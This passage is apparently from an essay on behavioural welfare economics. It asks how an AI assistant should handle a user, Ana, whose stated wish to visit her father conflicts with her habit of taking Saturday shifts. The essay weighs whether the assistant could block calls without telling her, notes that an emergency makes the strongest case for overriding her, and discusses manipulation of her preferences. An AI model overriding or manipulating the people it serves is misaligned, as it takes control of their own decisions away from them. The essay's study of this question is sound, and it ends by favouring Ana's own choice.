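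*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On this account, purifying someone's preferences doesn't require the odd psychology of an inner agent who reasons perfectly. But there is often more than one way to make a person's attitudes fit together. Ana could become consistent by working fewer Saturdays, or by admitting that pay comes first.

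Infante and colleagues show that inconsistency alone doesn't prove a mistake, but it doesn't follow that every moment deserves equal weight. If Ana regretted her shifts on weekdays and at weekends, on payday and at the end of the month, and hardly ever regretted a visit, the assistant would have good evidence that something was going wrong on Saturday mornings. That would justify raising it with her. Blocking the calls without telling her would require a further argument, because a person can have good reason to want to control her own decisions even when she makes them badly. Hausman himself, with Brynn Welch, objects to using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them, even for their own benefit, and contrasts this with rational persuasion. The case for overriding Ana is strongest in an emergency that leaves no time to ask her, especially if the harm would be hard to undo.

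### Acting only where both agree

A more cautious rule is to act for Ana only when what she says she wants and what the model predicts she wants support the same action. If the ward offered her a weekday shift at Saturday rates, for example, the assistant could book it, because she would earn the money and still see her father. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar rule for choices that vary with context. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the planner in this proposal respects a preference only if it holds however the options are presented, and otherwise accepts that the preference is ambiguous.

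On most Saturdays the two readings conflict, and this rule gives no guidance. If the assistant does nothing and leaves the calendar blank, the result is the same as following the "pay first" reading, because the manager calls and Ana says yes.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the ambiguity by discarding choices that people made when something impaired their attention or self-control. If the assistant discards the 16 Saturdays when Ana's manager called, as decisions made under pressure, only the visits remain, and her record matches what she says. But the result depends largely on who decides which choices to discard. Her manager might say the assistant should instead discard the Saturdays without a call, because no shift was on offer.

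The same difficulty arises in judging when an assistant has gone too far. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates or overrides someone's preferences when it pushes the person into situations where they choose badly by their own values. Encouraging the manager to call on Saturday morning would be manipulation if Ana puts visits first, but a service if she puts pay first. The assistant can't apply the test until it knows which she puts first.

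The assistant can, however, ask Ana to choose a procedure. On a Thursday, it could show her the count of 16 to 4, give both explanations, and ask what it should do when the ward calls. She might tell it to decline, but to put the call through if she asks again half an hour later. As Infante and colleagues could point out, this favours what Ana wants on Thursday over what she wants on Saturday. But the delay still gives her a say on Saturday, and she can change the rule on either day. If she asks for the call after half an hour, the assistant should put it through, even if its model predicts that she will regret the shift.
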